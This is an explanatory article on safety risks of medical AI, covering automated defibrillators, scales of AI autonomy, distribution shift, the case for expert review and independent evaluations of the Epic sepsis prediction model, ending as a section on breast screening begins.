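# AI in high-stakes medical decisions: safety risks and the case for keeping human experts in the loop

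## Who makes the medical judgement, and under what conditions

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that draws conclusions about patients from data such as scans, heart recordings, laboratory results or patients' own accounts of their symptoms. Much of it advises clinicians. Some of it answers patients directly, and in a few places it diagnoses disease or prescribes drugs before any clinician has looked at the case. Its safety depends partly on its accuracy. It also depends on who turns the output into a decision about a patient, and on whether the patients, equipment and questions in daily use resemble those in the tests. The automated external defibrillator, a much older and simpler machine, raises the same two issues.

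### The defibrillator

An automated external defibrillator (AED) is a portable device for treating cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Many arrests are caused by ventricular fibrillation (VF), a chaotic quivering of the heart's main pumping chambers. An electric shock can end VF if it comes soon enough, so shopping malls and airports keep AEDs on the wall. A bystander with no medical knowledge sticks two pads on the patient's chest. Through the pads, the device records the heart's electrical signal, the electrocardiogram (ECG), and determines whether to shock without a clinician first looking at the recording. In most models, the bystander then presses a button at a voice prompt to deliver any shock.

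Philips (2017), one of the manufacturers, describes how its devices reach that decision. The device first measures the electrical resistance between the pads. A high value suggests poor contact with the skin, so the device prompts the rescuer to press the pads down. It then checks for interference, because chest compressions, a moving stretcher or a pacemaker can disturb the ECG, sometimes with waves that look like a heart rhythm. It compares the ECG with other electrical measurements from the pads, and if the two rise and fall together and the disturbance is large, it interrupts the analysis and tells the rescuer not to touch the patient. After these checks, it classifies the rhythm in 4.5-second segments by three features: the heart rate, the shape of the main spike in each beat (narrow and sharp in a healthy heart, wide and smooth in one that is failing to pump), and how closely successive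 beats resemble each other.

The device uses a fixed boundary in these features to decide which rhythms to shock. The more disorganised the rhythm, the lower the heart rate at which it will shock, down to about 135 beats a minute for the most chaotic. It does not shock an infant's heart beating at 250 a minute with sharp, regular beats, or a nearly flat line with waves under 0.1 millivolt. It classifies the nearly flat line as asystole, the absence of electrical activity, which a shock does not help.

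Experts were involved, but years earlier. Philips collected more than 3,000 ECG segments, and three cardiologists labelled each one as shockable or not, with the majority deciding. They disagreed most about ventricular tachycardia (VT), a fast rhythm that sometimes comes with a pulse. The designers made the device shock VF readily but VT more selectively, because shocking more of the doubtful rhythms would also have meant shocking more people who should not be shocked.

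An AED's sensitivity is the share of people with a shockable rhythm that it flags, and its specificity is the share of people without one that it clears. The American Heart Association's goals are sensitivity above 90% for VF and above 75% for rapid VT, and specificity above 99% for a normal rhythm and above 95% for other rhythms that need no shock. Philips reports sensitivity of 99% for VF and 78% for VT, and specificity of 100% for all the non-shockable rhythms. It also reports sensitivity of 54% for fine VF, a weak form of fibrillation for which the Association sets no goal.

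*Public-Access Defibrillation and Survival after Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Hallstrom, Ornato and colleagues, 2004) tested whether AEDs save lives when laypeople use them. The investigators randomly assigned 993 shopping malls, apartment complexes and similar sites in North America to have volunteers trained either in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) alone or in CPR and the use of an AED kept on the site. CPR is the chest compressions and breaths that keep some blood moving. Thirty people from the sites with AEDs survived to leave hospital, against 15 from the others. The investigators compared counts of survivors because they expected AED sites to report and confirm more arrests, which would have distorted a survival rate. The doubling is statistically uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.07 to 3.77 times as many survivors), but nobody at any site received an inappropriate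 shock.

The volunteers in this trial had training and refresher sessions, and their sites had a response plan and a working ambulance service. Only two of the 45 survivors collapsed in residential buildings. The result therefore supports letting the machine decide within an organised scheme, but it is weaker evidence for a passer-by who has never seen an AED. In *The general public’s ability to operate automated external defibrillator*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues concluded from simulations that most untrained laypeople cannot operate an AED effectively. In a retest after three months, 26.1% of participants aged 55 to 65 delivered a shock, compared with 64.3% of those aged 25 to 54.

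Recordings from real cardiac arrests show that operators cause many of the errors in defibrillator use. *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* (2001) covers 3,448 rhythms recorded from 1995 to 1997. Shockable rhythms were treated correctly only 81% of the time. Of 132 errors, two were wrong shocks and 130 were failures to shock. Operators caused 70 of these failures and devices caused 55. In *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017) examined 1,114 recordings from 2012 to 2014 and found better devices, with a sensitivity of 99% for clear ventricular fibrillation and a specificity of 98%. The devices wrongly advised a shock 44 times, 28 of them because of the operator. Another 59 times, the device advised a shock but the operator failed to deliver it, removed the device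 or pushed the off button. Operators or the circumstances of use accounted for 72% of all errors.

The devices also make errors. Didon, Jekova and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system with integrated Analyze Whilst Compressing*, studied a newer AED that analyses the rhythm during chest compressions. During compressions, it recognised a flat line as non-shockable only 86.5% of the time. When this first reading suggests a shock, however, the device has the rescuer stop and takes a second, clean reading, after which it advised no shock for any of the flat lines. Children's rhythms are harder to classify. *Automated external defibrillator*, a paper on paediatric arrests, reports 9 missed rhythms among 85 that were shockable and 3 false alarms among 1,515 that were not. Hulleman, Blom and colleagues (2018), in *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation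 confuses an automated external defibrillator*, describe a man of 47 whose heart had almost stopped beating while its upper chambers went on fibrillating. The AED first classified this correctly, but when the few remaining beats paused, it misclassified the remaining atrial activity as VF and delivered a shock. Its threshold for a meaningful wave was 0.08 millivolt, lower than in other AEDs.

An AED works well without an expert for reasons that may not apply to other machines. It only has to answer one yes-or-no question. It collects data through its own pads and can withhold its analysis when the signal is bad. Its designers could accept more of one kind of error to reduce the other. The realistic alternative to relying on the machine's judgement is several minutes with no shock.

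### Judging and measuring

"Semantic judgement" here means a decision about what an observation means for the patient, such as whether a shadow is cancer, a pain is urgent, a drug should continue, or a heart rhythm calls for a shock. Recording the rhythm, taking the scan or measuring the blood pressure is not a semantic judgement, however much skill it needs.

AI can be involved in a medical judgement in three ways. First, an expert can judge with AI help. The software is then an assistive system, and its output goes to a qualified clinician, who makes the decision. Second, the machine can judge. An autonomous system's output takes effect without a clinician reviewing that case first. An AED counts as autonomous even though a person presses the button, because the bystander has no grounds of their own for disagreeing. Third, a layperson can judge with AI help, as when someone asks a chatbot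 whether a chest pain can wait until Monday. That person is free to ignore the answer but may not know enough to tell when they should.

Classifying real products this way takes care. Pomegranate Health's *When AI goes wrong* (2023), a podcast episode from the Royal Australasian College of Physicians, describes a review by David Lyell of Macquarie University and colleagues, who sorted 49 AI devices on the US regulator's register as of February 2020. They classed some devices as autonomous, even though a specialist would see the patient later, because the devices gave findings to non-specialists, who might accept them largely without question. They also counted software that moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list as autonomous, because it sets the order before the radiologist has looked at anything. They considered most devices that gave specialists a diagnosis to be assistive,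 because the output came with a message stating that the final diagnosis was the clinician's responsibility. Such a message assigns the judgement to the clinician but does not show that the clinician made one.

"Expert in the loop" needs a strict definition, which is that a qualified clinician reviews each case and can change the outcome before it takes effect. The more common phrase "human in the loop" is looser. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) point out that it covers two opposite designs. In some systems the software decides and people feed it corrections. In others, which Natarajan and colleagues would call "AI-in-the-loop", a person decides with input from the software. They also argue that the two designs need different tests. Accuracy on a data set may be a fair measure of software that decides alone, but where a physician decides,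 the test should measure how the physician does with the software and what happens to the patients.

Heart ultrasound is a good test of the line between measuring and judging because the measuring is hard. An operator has to find standard views of a moving organ between the ribs, which usually takes years to learn. Trost, Rodrigues and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Empowers Novice Users to Acquire Diagnostic-Quality Echocardiography*, gave eight nurses who had never used ultrasound half a day of training and practice on up to nine patients each. Software called HeartFocus then showed the nurses in real time how to move the probe, and recorded a clip automatically once the image was good enough. Each of 240 patients had one scan from a nurse using the software and another from an expert without it, and five cardiologists judged the scans without knowing who had done them.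 All 240 of the nurses' scans were good enough to assess the four main features, including the size and function of the left ventricle, the heart's main pump.

The nurses did worse on some of the other views. Their images of the large vein that returns blood to the heart were good enough in 78.3% of patients, against 98.3% for the experts. When the software recorded a clip automatically, 99.7% of clips were of diagnostic quality, compared with 40.5% when the nurse had to override it and record by hand. The software's maker funded the trial, which had no group of nurses scanning without the software. Kumar, Baum and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison among doctors in a smaller randomised trial, *Limited echocardiogram acquisition by novice clinicians aided with deep learning*. They lent 38 hospital doctors a portable ultrasound device for two weeks and gave half of them AI guidance.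 Those who had the guidance then completed a five-view scan in a median of about two and a half minutes, against nearly four and a half for the rest, and their images scored higher.

In both trials the AI helped with the measuring. HeartFocus does judge whether a picture is good enough, but that is a judgement about the picture, and Trost and colleagues state that interpretation remains a cardiologist's job. An error in guidance mostly produces a bad image, which a cardiologist can recognise as bad. (A cardiologist can't inspect a view that nobody recorded, so this protection has a hole in it. Fournel, Feragen and Tolsgaard (2026), in *Risks of automation in medicine*, cite a study of pregnancy scans in which AI tools saved a satisfactory set of views in 73% of cases and manual scanning in 98%.)

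The risk changes when the same kind of software also interprets the picture. *AI-Assisted Handheld Echocardiography by Nonexpert Operators*, a review of portable heart scanners, reports that intensive care staff with little ultrasound training obtained usable views in about 96% of scans. When AI then estimated from such views how much blood the heart was pumping, its specificity for a seriously weak heart was 90%, but its sensitivity was only 56 to 70%. At that rate, it would miss 30 to 44 of every 100 patients with seriously weak hearts. The picture could be good in each of those cases, and no one would notice the error unless a cardiologist looked at it. Of the 20 doctors who answered a survey at the end of Kumar and colleagues' trial, 70% would trust an ultrasound machine's automatic interpretation, and the same share would trust its guidance on where to hold the probe.

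### Scales of autonomy

Several people have tried to rank medical AI tools, from those that clean up an image to those that treat a patient without being asked. In 2018, the radiologist Luke Oakden-Rayner proposed ranking them by risk. The lowest-risk systems process data for a human to read. Next come triage systems, which change the order in which patients get attention, then systems that diagnose on their own, and finally systems that predict on their own what will happen to a patient. Risk rises with each level because there is less for a human to check. He worried at the time that regulators were letting products move to higher-risk levels without asking for stronger evidence.

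Bitterman and colleagues (2020) graded medical AI on five levels, an idea borrowed from self-driving cars. The level depends on who watches for trouble and responds to it, whether a backup decision-maker is expected and available, and how narrow the medical field and population are. A system that acts alone on one condition in one clinic therefore sits lower than one meant to act alone anywhere. They thought a system safe in any medical setting was unlikely in the near term, because each new field and population needs its own clinical evaluation. They wanted systems validated as assistive tools before anyone tested them as autonomous ones. They also tied the levels to legal liability. The clinician is liable for decisions made with an assistive tool, while the developer is liable for those made by an autonomous one, as the American Medical Association recommended. At the levels in between,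 where a clinician serves as backup, liability depends on whether the software or the clinician made the mistake.

The newest scale responds to software that can act as well as advise. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, distinguish five levels:

| Level | Name | Who authorises the action |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The system prepares no action |
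| A1 | Advisory decision support | The system advises but prepares no action |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | A person approves each prepared action before release |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | The system acts within limits, with no approval of the single case |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | As A3, with wider and more adaptable scope |

Liu and Liu consider two boundaries between levels the most important. At A2, unlike A1, the software prepares things that can take effect, such as a drug order waiting for a signature. At A3, the signature is no longer required. Each level applies to a particular task and action in a particular workflow, so one product can be at A1 for one job and A3 for another. Liu and Liu do not treat the higher levels as a goal, and they ask for an "autonomy safety case" for each grant of authority. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by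 evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

The defibrillator is hard to place on this scale. Liu and Liu define A2 by informed human approval, which a bystander who presses the button but cannot read an ECG is unable to give. On that reading, the AED acts at A3 within very tight limits, and so would any system whose human reviewer clicks "approve" without being able to tell a good output from a bad one.

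### Conditions of use

What each of these levels means in practice depends on the setting. An uncontrolled environment is one where the users, equipment, patients or inputs are not held to the conditions under which the system was tested. In a shopping mall, the patients and users are uncontrolled, since anyone may collapse and anyone may help. The AED compensates by controlling the equipment and inputs, with its own pads and sensors and a prompt to stand clear. Ultrasound offers less control. Fournel and colleagues note that the patient, the position of the foetus, the type and angle of the probe, and the pressure of the hand all vary from scan to scan. Hospitals also replace ultrasound machines more often than other equipment, so a model can end up being used with a new machine soon after testing ends.

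A difference between the cases a system was built and tested on and the cases it meets in use is called distribution shift. It can arise without anything visibly going wrong, simply because different people start using a test. Suppose a test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each, and 1,000 people take it in a specialist clinic where 10% of them are ill. It flags 90 of the 100 ill people. It also flags 90 of the 900 healthy ones. So half of the positive results are right. Now 1,000 people from the general public take the same test, and 1% are ill. The test flags 9 of the 10 who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are not, and about 8% of the positive results are right. The general rule is

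share of positives that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of those tested who are ill. The test has not become worse at its job, and a negative result is even more reassuring than before (1 in 892 of those it clears is ill, against 10 in 820 in the clinic). But a doctor, or a frightened person at home, who reads a positive result the way the specialists did will be wrong most of the time.

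This also explains some of the AED's good record, because people attach it to someone who has collapsed. In the recordings of Zijlstra and colleagues, about a third of the analysis periods contained a shockable rhythm, and 96% of the recommendations to shock were correct. If the same device, with the same specificity, were attached to every shopper in a mall, almost all of its recommendations to shock would be false alarms.

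### The argument for an expert in the loop

People who want a clinician to review each case usually rely on five claims, though they seldom spell out all of them:

1. What an observation means depends on context that the system may not receive.
2. Unfamiliar inputs often cause errors that come without warning.
3. Experts notice such errors where laypeople do not.
4. Experts who review a system's output correct more errors than they add.
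5. Requiring an expert does not cost more, in care that people then go without, than it saves.

These are factual claims that may be true of one system but not another, and the argument depends on most of them being true at once. If the system has complete context and familiar inputs, a reviewer has few errors to catch. If reviewers miss the errors, or introduce as many as they fix, review delays the decision without improving it.

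Natarajan and colleagues give an example of missing context. A physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, and the software warns against them because the patient has diabetes. The physician may already know that and have decided that the acute pain matters more. Or the patient may never have mentioned the diabetes, in which case the physician lacked context. Since either the physician or the software may lack context, the example supports comparing the information available to both. With an AED, the ECG contains nearly everything needed for the decision, but in the public access trial, two of the 239 people whom ambulance crews treated for cardiac arrest had advance directives, which record a person's wishes about treatment. These were discovered only after the resuscitation attempt, so the crews on the spot had no more context than the machine.

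There is wide agreement about silent errors. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, trace them to software that learns misleading patterns from its training data and transfers poorly to new settings, and they warn that these errors may go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. Fournel and colleagues cite a model that estimates the age of a pregnancy, whose average error ranged from 1.45 to 7.73 days when it worked from poorly outlined images. Such errors are hard to spot because a date that is a week out looks the same as a correct one. When a system rates urgency, the dangerous error is under-triage, or rating a case as less urgent than it is, because a patient who hears that all is well has no reason to come back. One remedy is deferral, in which the system hands a case to a human instead of deciding it, but this only works on cases the system can recognise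 as doubtful. Testing before release also has limits. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, argue that good results before clinical use are not enough to show that a system is safe in practice, partly because people behave differently in a laboratory.

A cardiologist shown the ECG of the 47-year-old man could have seen what the AED missed, which a volunteer with a few hours of CPR training could not. But even trained clinicians may overlook errors they could recognise, because they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. Fournel and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases. Their accuracy rose from 73% to 76% with help from a good model and fell to 62% with a biased one. Explanations from the biased model brought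 it back only to 64%. These clinicians were not under pressure from waiting patients, so the drop may well be larger in practice.

Reviewers also add errors of their own. In the AED recordings, people failed to deliver 59 advised shocks, while the devices wrongly advised a shock 44 times. Zijlstra and colleagues concluded that fully automatic devices might prevent most errors. The operators were not cardiologists, so this does not refute a claim about experts, but it does show that a human step has a failure rate that ought to be measured. That rate may also rise over time through deskilling, in which clinicians lose their own ability by relying on a tool. Fournel and colleagues cite Stephen Casner, who found that pilots' minds wandered more in simulators as the automation did more. Casner thought it backward to have people act as a safety net for computers, and would have had computers monitor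 people instead.

The harm from requiring an expert depends on what happens when none is available. In the public access trial, the first reading of the heart rhythm came 6.0 minutes after the emergency call at sites with AEDs and 8.7 minutes after it at the others, and twice as many people survived at the AED sites. Requiring a cardiologist to approve each shock would have caused a delay many times longer than the 2.7 minutes saved. In other cases the harm is slower and harder to count. Without autonomous eye screening, for example, a person who has no specialist may get no examination at all. AI-guided ultrasound suggests that this harm can be reduced while keeping the expert. Trost and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 40,000 cardiologists and more than five million primary care doctors and nurses. If nurses take the images and cardiologists only read them, the same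 40,000 cardiologists can assess more hearts.

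## The Epic sepsis alarm: how an assistive tool can fail

An assistive system leaves the decision with a clinician, which should limit the harm its errors can do. Challen (2019), in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, gave sepsis prediction as an example where the benefits of such a system were clear, because software can monitor large volumes of data while clinicians look at the whole patient. By then, hundreds of American hospitals had begun to install the Epic Sepsis Model. Researchers have since compared its warnings with patients' outcomes and with what their doctors were already doing.

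### Sepsis and the score

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's out-of-control response to an infection. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis* puts sepsis-related deaths at about 21.4 million worldwide in 2021, nearly a third of all deaths. The early symptoms of sepsis are vague. Tom Valley, an intensive care doctor quoted in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions*, says it can be really hard to tell which patients with an infection can go home with antibiotics and which may need intensive care.

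*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. But not every patient with suspected sepsis needs antibiotics immediately. According to *The evolution of sepsis care*, the 2026 international guidelines call for antibiotics within one hour when sepsis is highly probable and within three hours when it is possible, with more caution when it is unlikely. A useful alarm would help doctors tell these groups apart sooner.

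Epic Systems' sepsis model runs inside the company's electronic health record software. The original version, released in 2018, uses penalised logistic regression. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* lists demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data among its inputs. The model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. If the total is z, the estimated risk is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), which rises from near 0 to near 1 as z grows. The penalty keeps the weights small during training, so that the model is less likely to fit coincidences.

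The model scores a patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes throughout a hospital stay. The University of Michigan's hospital set it to alert staff at a score of 6 or more, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. A clinician then decides whether to examine the patient, order tests or do nothing.

### The first large outside test

Karandeep Singh and colleagues at Michigan published an independent evaluation in 2021. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019, and found sepsis in 2,552 of the hospitalisations (7%). Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. They found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the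 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). It flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 18% of the total, but only 843 of those (about 12%) involved sepsis, so staff would have had to evaluate eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors had given antibiotics in good time anyway in all but 183 of the 843, so the model flagged about 38 patients for each one whom the alarm might have helped.

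In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh gives two reasons for the gap between the two AUROC figures. Epic identified its sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong under those definitions. But a model built that way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it, and clinicians miss some cases.

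The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the original model, covering 922,754 patients, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Chance explained almost none of the variation between sites, so a hospital could not infer its own results from another's.

### Learning from doctors' orders

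Suppose a patient on a ward becomes feverish and confused. At 8:00 a doctor suspects sepsis and enters orders in the electronic record for a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood), a lactate measurement (lactate rises when tissues are short of oxygen) and antibiotics. In the records used to train the model, patients with such orders had sepsis far more often than patients without them, so the orders raise the patient's risk score. At 8:15 the software recalculates the score, finds that it has crossed the threshold, and alerts the doctor who placed the orders. At 8:50 the last results come in and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. An evaluator who compares the time of the alert with the time of diagnosis will credit the model with a correct prediction and 35 minutes' warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis and learned nothing from the alert.

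*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how much of the original model's accuracy came from cases like this. The study used 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. The study treated the first such order as a sign that the clinician suspected sepsis, and calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

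| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model, tested on the same patients, therefore looks very good or useless depending on when the evaluator stops counting its predictions. The last row is the relevant one for a doctor who has not yet thought of sepsis.

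Some of the fall has a more innocent explanation. Early in a stay there is less information to work with: a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders by the time of first suspicion, against 79 by the time patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored doctors' orders and used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. So early sepsis is hard to predict from these records at all, and the Epic model's reliance on clinicians' actions probably made it worse. (An order is also an imperfect sign of suspicion, since doctors measure lactate for other reasons.)

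Replacing billing codes with a better definition of sepsis does not fully solve the timing problem. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, the definition that many newer models use in training. A model could predict Sepsis-3 several hours ahead and still alert after an attentive clinician would have started treatment.

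### Alert fatigue and the pandemic

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that sets in when staff receive many warnings and most of them are wrong. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that about 60% of alerts should be right for a reasonable balance between fatigue and better decisions. The original Epic model was far below that. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that, across the sepsis alerts tested in emergency departments, the share that was right ranged from 5.8% to 54%.

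The number of alerts can also shift without anyone changing the software. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts as the first COVID-19 patients arrived. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first case to 21% three weeks after it. The daily total of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients by then. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

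This is a distribution shift, though the count alone does not show that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, and the remaining patients were sicker on average, so high scores may have been correct for more of them. But even an accurate alert could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections and COVID-19 is viral. The nurses noticed the problem because there were too many alerts. If the same change in patients had instead reduced the number of alerts, the nurses would have been much less likely to notice.

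### TREWS and the evidence on survival

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, had better results. In 2022 Roy Adams and colleagues reported that, among patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged, mortality was 18.7% lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when it went unconfirmed for longer. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* notes that the researchers call this an association, because a late response may be a sign of a small or overwhelmed care team. Such a team might also be slow to give fluids and antibiotics, so its patients would do worse with or without an alarm. The researchers adjusted for as many differences as they could, but they did not randomly assign patients to prompt or late confirmation.

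The comparison also included only patients whom TREWS had flagged, so it cannot show how patients would have fared in a hospital without TREWS, or what happened to those TREWS missed. Comparing a hospital before and after it adopted the system would not settle this either, because the hospital may already have had an alarm. The hospital in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, which reports interviews with 20 clinicians about working with TREWS, had previously used a rule-based pop-up for sepsis.

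Before-and-after studies can also show a fall in mortality because staff diagnose more mild cases. This may affect the one study that credits the original Epic model with saving lives, which found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began. Dutta and colleagues are wary of it because it identified sepsis from billing codes and because an alert campaign makes staff more likely to notice mild cases. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis in a year and 20 die. The next year it has an alarm, and staff also diagnose 50 milder cases, of whom 2 die. Mortality falls from 20% to under 15%, even though the alarm has saved no one. Kamran and colleagues cite a different study of the Epic model that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics, the most obvious way for an alarm to help.

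The evidence on sepsis alarms in general is mixed. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced alerts, while *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients* concludes that automated screening, with or without AI, has not consistently improved care or outcomes. Randomised evidence is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies had examined clinical outcomes rather than just diagnostic accuracy. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour when staff had machine-learning alerts, against about 60% with usual care. This is good evidence that an alarm can speed up treatment, but a gain of eight percentage points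 may be too small to produce a detectable drop in deaths.

### The revised Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the single weighted sum with a large set of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and hospitals can train it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four American health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the original's from 0.65 to 0.84. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new version's AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases it caught, its score crossed the threshold a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that first order, depending on the site.

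This is a real improvement on the model that Kamran and colleagues tested. However, the AUROC overstates how useful the alerts are, because sepsis is rare. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13 to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Even at the site with the fewest false alarms, where the model correctly cleared 96% of patients without sepsis, only one flag in five was correct, because fewer than 2% of patients there had the condition.

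The model may perform worse for staff than a patient-level evaluation suggests, because each patient gets dozens of scores during a stay. A patient-level evaluation takes the highest score and counts one success if it crossed the threshold in time, whereas a nurse has to deal with every alert as it comes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluated the new version both ways. The AUROC was 0.86 by patient but 0.62 by individual score, with roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. Hospitals can suppress repeat alerts for some hours after the first, which reduces interruptions but does not make any alert more accurate.

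One weakness of the four-system study is that clinicians saw the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders are part of the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert itself can help a patient meet that definition. Sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect unlikely. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, with the scores hidden from clinicians. Over 198,494 encounters, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used. With a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases a median of 3.4 hours ahead, but it flagged 21% of all patients, and 11% of the flags were correct.

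The new version's accuracy may still depend partly on clinicians' suspicions. Dutta and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not drop significantly when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis, which holds when the cutoff is blood cultures or antibiotics. But when they used the first lactate order as the cutoff, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The new version was also less accurate where patients were sickest, with an AUROC of 0.76 in intensive care compared with 0.90 in emergency departments.

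Wong and colleagues report that published performance figures for three rival models, TREWS, COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch, are generally higher than those for the new Epic model. Such comparisons are unreliable because the hospitals and patients differ, but *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review, reports that Sepsis Watch performed well across several health systems, which few models have done. Epic's model remains one of the most widely used in American hospitals. In August 2025, Epic said that 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original.

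### False alarms and silent misses

In the 2021 evaluation, the original model raised 6,128 false alarms and missed 1,709 cases. Each false alarm took up somebody's time and could have led to unnecessary antibiotics, but it also prompted a clinician who could disagree with it to consider the patient. The missed cases gave clinicians no alert to assess. Lowering the threshold would turn some misses into alerts, but it would also add false alarms and fatigue, and a tired nurse might then dismiss a true alert and miss the case anyway.

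Most missed cases are still treated. In Kamran and colleagues' data, clinicians ordered at least one of the relevant tests or treatments in 94% of hospitalisations with sepsis, usually before the patient met the criteria. An alarm that fails to go off does the most harm where staff have come to depend on it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes people as least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are near the end of a shift. Automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal. A nurse with a full ward may take a silent alarm as such advice, although it is not. If so, a case missed by the better Epic model could be more dangerous than one missed by the old model, which staff had good reason to ignore.

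Missing information makes this worse. Challen and colleagues recommend that software make no prediction when it has too little data. Consistent with this, Epic advises hospitals to disregard the new model's scores in the first hour if no blood count is available. At Michigan, however, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so they had no usable score beforehand. Wong and colleagues left them out of the accuracy figures. If the model catches 60% of the rest, it catches about 42% of all sepsis cases at the hospital. Doctors probably suspected sepsis in many of the excluded patients already. But unless the screen states that there is no valid score, a patient the model cannot assess looks the same to staff as one with a low risk score.

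These figures leave out some missed cases. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if clinicians took a culture and gave antibiotics. If doctors didn't suspect a patient's sepsis and the software didn't flag it, the patient is recorded as not having had sepsis, and the lack of an alert is counted as correct.

Wong and colleagues' proposed remedies for false alarms include team discussions and bedside checks by nurses to identify the true alerts. These put an expert in the loop only for flagged patients. To catch sepsis cases that the alarm misses, someone has to assess patients whether or not it has sounded. Manual screening does this, usually by having a nurse check at-risk patients at the bedside. Many hospitals already use manual screening, some alongside an automated alarm.

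## Breast screening and colonoscopy: how AI changes what experts do

Unlike a sepsis alarm, which interrupts clinicians who are busy with other patients, the software used in breast screening and colonoscopy marks an image the expert is already looking at, so a wrong mark should be easy to dismiss. Large studies show that radiologists can find more cancers with this kind of help, but in smaller experiments they also missed cancers that the software failed to mark and that they would have found without it.

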